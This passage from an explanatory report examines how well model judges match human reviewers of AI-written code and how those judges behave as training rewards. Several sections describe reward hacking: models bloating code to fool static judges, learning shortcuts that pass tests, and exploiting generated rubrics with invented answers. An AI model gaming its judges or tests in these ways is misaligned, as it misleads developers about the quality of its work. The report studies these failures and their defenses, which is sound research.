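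Individual raters agreed with the consensus more than the judge did, with an average kappa of 0.76. But they had helped to form that consensus, which gave them the same advantage as the raters in DevAI's debate.

More detailed criteria may help further. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), a judge with a detailed acceptance contract for each requirement, and with the relevant code already located, matched an expert consensus on 95.2% of 750 verdicts, compared with 78.0% for an agent that searched the repository itself.

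### Trace2Eval: eleven kinds of quality

Sanitizer bugs are a narrow kind of task. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) took 129 tasks from people's real sessions with coding agents and graded the results on 11 dimensions, which they based on people's explanations of why they preferred one program over another. Of these explanations, 58.5% mentioned whether the program did what the user asked, and 33.8% mentioned whether it ran.

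To test their judge, the researchers had two experienced developers independently score 56 programs as 0, 1 or 2 on each dimension. A third person read their scores and reasons, inspected the programs and set the final scores. The judge read the code and used evidence from running the programs. Its score was the rounded average of three attempts. The figures below are Cohen's kappas. The last two columns compare each rater with the final scores.

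| Dimension | Human–human | Judge–human | Human–final | Judge–final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Runs correctly | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Uses real data | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Efficiency | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Cost of repair | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
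| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Interface | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Presentation of information | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Extra features | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

People agreed most on whether a program runs, which they can check by trying it. They agreed no more than chance on whether its code is readable. Some of the low values may arise because most programs got the same score. The judge's kappa of exactly zero on robustness suggests that it gave every program the same score.

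The judge beat the human average on only one dimension, extra features, by 0.14 to 0.12. The win is weak because the third person's scores on that dimension averaged 0.70 points higher than the first two people's, so the final scores disagreed with both of them, and the judge happened to be closer to the more generous view. The judge also did about as well as people or better on architecture by raw agreement.

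The final-score columns favour the humans, because the third person had seen the humans' scores and reasons but not the judge's. The first two columns are a fairer comparison. In them, the judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on all 11 dimensions, even though the researchers had revised the judge's instructions over several rounds to match the final scores, apparently on the same programs.

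*Trace2Eval* nevertheless concludes that the judge can partly replace human assessment, citing 93.0% agreement on usability, compared with 92.9% for people. This measure counts two raters as agreeing whenever both gave a zero or both gave something higher. If few programs deserved a zero, a judge that never gave one would also score well, so the figure is weak evidence that the judge can recognize unusable programs.

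### Mistakes or different preferences

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Both happened among the 34 disputed patches in Google's study. In 15 cases a rater had overlooked a requirement, and in two the raters disagreed about whether the code was correct. Careful checking can settle these disagreements. In nine other cases the raters disagreed about whether to accept unnecessary changes, and in eight the rubric was unclear, incomplete or open to different interpretations. Someone has to decide what the standard should be before closer inspection of the code can settle those.

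Shi, Wei and colleagues suggest treating any patch with unnecessary changes as invalid. This rule would make the raters more consistent, but it wouldn't show that those who accepted such patches were wrong.

Some of these differences persist even when the reviewers talk to each other. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a patch to Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. One reviewer approved the patch, and another blocked it because they wanted it to cover more. The two reviewers argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author gave up on the patch.

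Suppose ten maintainers review a patch that fixes a bug and also tidies a nearby function, and six accept it. If the four rejections are mistakes, the patch should pass and a judge that rejects it is wrong. Adding reviewers or training them better will make that clearer. But if the four firmly object to unrelated changes, adding reviewers will only give a better estimate of how many maintainers share their objection. A judge that rejects the patch would then be right by those four maintainers' standard, and a judge trained to match the majority would learn to ignore that standard.

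One way to tell careless mistakes from settled preferences would be to have the same people review the same patches again after a few months, with the same instructions. The mistakes would often change between reviews, while the preferences would mostly stay the same. Neither METR's study nor Google's did this. Google's raters repeated their reviews, but with different rubrics.

How to read METR's correction depends on why maintainers reject patches. If they reject good patches by mistake, dividing by 0.68 helps to estimate how many AI patches are good enough. If they consistently apply a stricter standard than the project did in the past, the uncorrected 39% is the better estimate of how many test-passing patches they would merge, and the corrected 58% only shows how AI patches compare with human ones.

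A single score also hides differences in what people want. *Trace2Eval* gives accuracy 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%, based on experts' priorities. With the agent software OpenHands, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both score 82.9 overall, but GPT-5.5 leads on accuracy (84.1 to 82.6) and Gemini 3.6 Flash leads on user experience (70.7 to 65.5). Weighting all three equally would put Gemini 3.6 Flash about one point ahead. Publishing the separate scores lets readers apply their own weights, although the judge's low agreement with people makes small differences unreliable under any weighting.

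FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, lets each project's maintainers define what they would merge. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues report that the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and marked some criteria as blockers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The grading also checks some things that ordinary tests miss. For example, it runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail because the problem is still there. For complex tasks, a model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose.

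In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function. The maintainer treated this as a blocker, so the solution scored zero. Another maintainer might have considered it minor and accepted the patch.

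## Qwen's judges as training rewards

Companies also use judges to train models, so a judge's verdicts affect what the model writes later. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for the same request, a judge gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In rejection sampling, developers keep only the outputs that score well and train the model to imitate them. Alibaba's Qwen team used both methods with its own judges and published the results in *The Verification Horizon* in June 2026.

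A judge that agrees with people before training may not agree with them afterwards. Training favours high-scoring outputs, including those the judge overrates, so the judge's mistakes become more common, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

Suppose that of every 1,000 web pages a model writes, 100 are excellent and 900 are ordinary. The judge gives the excellent pages 9 out of 10. It gives 890 of the ordinary pages 5, but overrates the other ten and gives them 10. The judge therefore scores 99% of the pages correctly. A developer now generates several pages and keeps the one with the highest score.

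| Pages to choose from | Average score of the winner | Winner is excellent | Winner is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 33% | 4% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 72% | 18% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 10.0 | 1% | 99% |

The highest-scoring of n pages is excellent with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.89ⁿ. Choosing from a moderate number of pages helps a great deal, but past a certain point the score keeps rising while the quality falls. Training can make this worse by making overrated pages more common than one in 100.

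Selection can also work poorly without such extreme mistakes. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing which prompts tended to get good answers, which doesn't help to choose between answers to one prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have made.

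Part of the problem was that the judge gave two answers the same score about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%.

### The static judge

Qwen's static judge for web pages reads the source code and screenshots and marks a checklist that averages 26 items. About 38% of the items concern functionality, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

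The team tested two judge models on 671 tasks, using pages made by eight models. The published correlations imply that one judge ordered four of the 28 pairs of models differently from people, and the other judge ordered three differently. The two judges disagreed with each other on at most one pair. Stricter instructions lowered the scores without changing the rankings.

Ties may explain why these judges matched people on well under half of single comparisons, but *The Verification Horizon* doesn't break the figure down. The judge that ranked the models better did worse on these comparisons. This matters because training compares several outputs from one model for the same request, and ranking eight different models correctly is weak evidence that a judge can do that.

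The team reports that rubrics made human annotators agree more, partly because annotators became less likely to prefer an impressive page that didn't work. It also reports that rubrics improved the judges' agreement with people and with each other. The size of either effect is unknown, because the team gives no figure for the human improvement and published no judge results without rubrics.

When static judges supplied the reward, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. A judge that can't run the code may give credit for features that don't work, as GPT-4.1 did in WebDevJudge, so extra code can look like extra functionality.

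### A judge that uses the page

The team then built an interactive judge, which works in three steps:

1. A planner reads the structure of the page and the checklist, and writes a complete list of actions, such as filling in a form and clicking "Submit".
2. A browser carries out the actions and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

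Unlike AppEvalPilot, which chooses its actions as it goes along, Qwen's planner writes them all in advance, so it can't react if a button opens something unexpected. But the method costs less to run and avoids a chain of decisions in which one mistake leads to the next.

In reinforcement learning, the model trained with the interactive judge got higher test scores than those trained with two static versions, and the length of its programs stayed stable. The team attributes this to rewarding the page's behaviour instead of its code. That is probably part of the reason, but the interactive judge reads the code too. The team also doesn't report which judge gave the test scores. If it was the interactive one, the comparison favoured the model trained with it.

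A human evaluation provides better evidence. The team generated four pages per request, filtered them with the interactive judge, and trained an early version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the remaining pages. The model's score in the human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. On an automated benchmark, its rating rose from 1509 to 1545, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the old version. The team didn't train another copy on randomly chosen pages, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the judge's choices.

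### Choosing training data for long tasks

For long tasks, in which a model builds a whole repository from a specification, the team did include a random comparison. The team's agentic judge turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and tests the repository, and gives an overall score.

The researchers first checked how often the judge picked the best of up to four repositories, using each original project's tests as the standard. Early versions sometimes repaired the code before grading it or excused failed tests. Instructions to test the whole program, make no repairs and limit unnecessary reading raised accuracy from 57.9% to 67.4%. Adding many more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

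The best judge also depends on the purpose. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best repository 67.3% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 54.5%. But the repositories that DeepSeek rated at least 8 averaged slightly higher on the tests, at 61.1% compared with 59.5% for Qwen's. A developer who only needs to discard bad examples could use either judge.

The team then trained Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which had scored 11.41 before training, on three sets of examples.

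| Training examples | Number | 150 steps | 300 steps | About 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Rated at least 8 by the judge | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| All available | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

Selecting training examples by the judge's score beat random selection by 1.91 points at the end of training. This gain is small next to the ten points that random examples added, and it is uncertain because scores can shift by as much during training. The model trained on all the examples lost two points between 300 and 450 steps, then gained 3.6. That model finished with the highest score, so the judge was mainly useful for saving computation.

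### Measuring a judge's accuracy during training

None of these experiments tracked how often the judge was right as training went on. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this for written answers to medical and science questions. They trained a small model with either a weak or a strong judge and had three leading models check the judge's verdicts. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to mark as met and counted how many all three checkers rejected.

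| Judge used in training | Agreement with checkers before training | New passes rejected, early | New passes rejected, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28% | 19–28% |

Training teaches the model to produce whatever the judge passes, so the judge's mistakes are concentrated among the answers that newly pass. Its 83% agreement on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the verdicts that drove training.

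Using the stronger judge avoided the upward trend but couldn't make up for flaws in the rubrics. After training with that judge, graders using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, but graders without them preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

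These studies use stronger models as the standard, but those models can also be wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly avoids this problem by planting known biases in a judge and observing how the model being trained comes to exploit them.

The closest evidence for software comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model mostly on browser games, using a judge that plays them. With this judge alone, the model's functionality score on a separate benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but its appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The judge had overlooked the plainer design when the functionality improved. A judge that uses the page is therefore still vulnerable to reward hacking, although using the page may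 prevent the problem of longer code.

The researchers then subtracted points when a game looked clearly worse than a reference game made by GPT-5.5. The appearance score recovered to 82.3, while the functionality score was 58.2, still above its starting score. The reference was useful even though many other designs would have been acceptable, because the judge only penalised games that looked worse and ignored other differences.

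### Must judges be rebuilt?

*The Verification Horizon* sets three requirements for a judge. It must be scalable enough to score the huge number of outputs that training produces, faithful to what the user wanted, and robust, meaning that its verdicts stay accurate while a model is being trained on them. The paper argues that most methods meet only two of these. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of the user's intent. Model judges are scalable and can be faithful, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow.

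The team concludes from this that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their judges. The best evidence for this conclusion comes from bug-fixing tasks, where the reward was a set of tests and the model learned shortcuts that passed them without properly solving the problem. The team added a monitor that penalised known shortcuts, and updated it whenever a review of recent attempts found new ones. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed by using a shortcut was 28.6% without the monitor and 0.6% with it. The share that passed without using a shortcut was 40.2% without the monitor and 60.5% with it. The monitor also counted the shortcuts, so any it missed would be recorded as passes without a shortcut.

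But the team never compared a monitor it kept updating with one it left alone, so the experiments don't show that every fixed judge eventually fails. They do show that better judges produce better models.

Other studies have improved results without rebuilding the judge. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), training ignores a random share of the criteria at each step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones. With ordinary training on medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On science questions, ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training.

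In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build web applications, using a verifier that runs each one and combines fixed checks with a model's visual assessment. They describe no rebuilding during training. On their own benchmark, the share of requirements met rose from 64.8% to 72.8%. On another benchmark, the average score rose from 41.1 to 62.4 because more applications ran (80.3%, up from 48.5%). Among those that ran, the average fell from about 85 to 78, perhaps because the newly working ones were for harder tasks.

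These results make rebuilding the judge look less urgent than the Qwen team suggests, at least over one training run. They don't show that the same judge would still work for a much more capable model. A developer can check by having people grade a fresh sample of the current model's outputs, especially those the judge scored highest.

### Criteria written by models

Frequent rebuilding would require far more criteria than people can write, so models would have to write many of them. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository and then wrote weighted criteria for a good fix. GPT-5 used them to grade 16 patches without running any code, and the system chose the patch with the highest score. The table shows how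 often the chosen patch passed the hidden tests, with separate results for patches written by two models. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over random choice the system achieved, the same measure as in Landesberg's study.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% | 38% and 36% |
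| Direct verdict on each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% | 50% and 41% |
| Criteria written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% | 63% and 56% |
| With the hidden tests | 51.4% | 65.6% | 100% |

Criteria written without access to the repository did worse, by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. Inspecting the code makes criteria more precise but can make them too narrow. One criterion requires a new method with a particular name in a particular class, so it would fail a correct fix made elsewhere. The projects' own accepted fixes earned only 82% of the points on average and lost the rest mainly over where and how much to edit.

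The researchers also had GPT-5 review patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the criteria. GPT-5 rated 54% of the failed criteria as useful, for example because the patch had missed the root cause, and 46% as having little value. Choosing among 16 patches is also much less likely to exploit flaws in the criteria than training is. Raghavendra and colleagues leave using the criteria as a training reward to future work and name reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

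*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested generated criteria against answers written to exploit them. Each task asks for an answer that the supplied documents don't support. In one, the user wants a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no trials on preventing infection. A model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on that point for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer that explained the missing evidence scored 36.

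Such attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen as especially vulnerable, the rates were 36% to 98%, but attacks never succeeded against rubrics based on a checked list of permitted and forbidden claims. The generated criteria, not the tasks, were therefore at fault. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for three of them but did not eliminate the problem.

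Similar requests occur in software development, although the tasks themselves aren't software. A user might ask for a currency converter with live exchange rates when the developer has no source for them. The criterion "the app displays today's rate" would reward an invented rate over a message that the rate is unavailable.

The measured success rate of the attacks also depends on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacks and their scores unchanged and replaced only the model that decided whether each answer was dishonest. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It isn't clear which model was most accurate, because all three relied on the same list of claims, and some reference answers meant to be honest left out things the list required.
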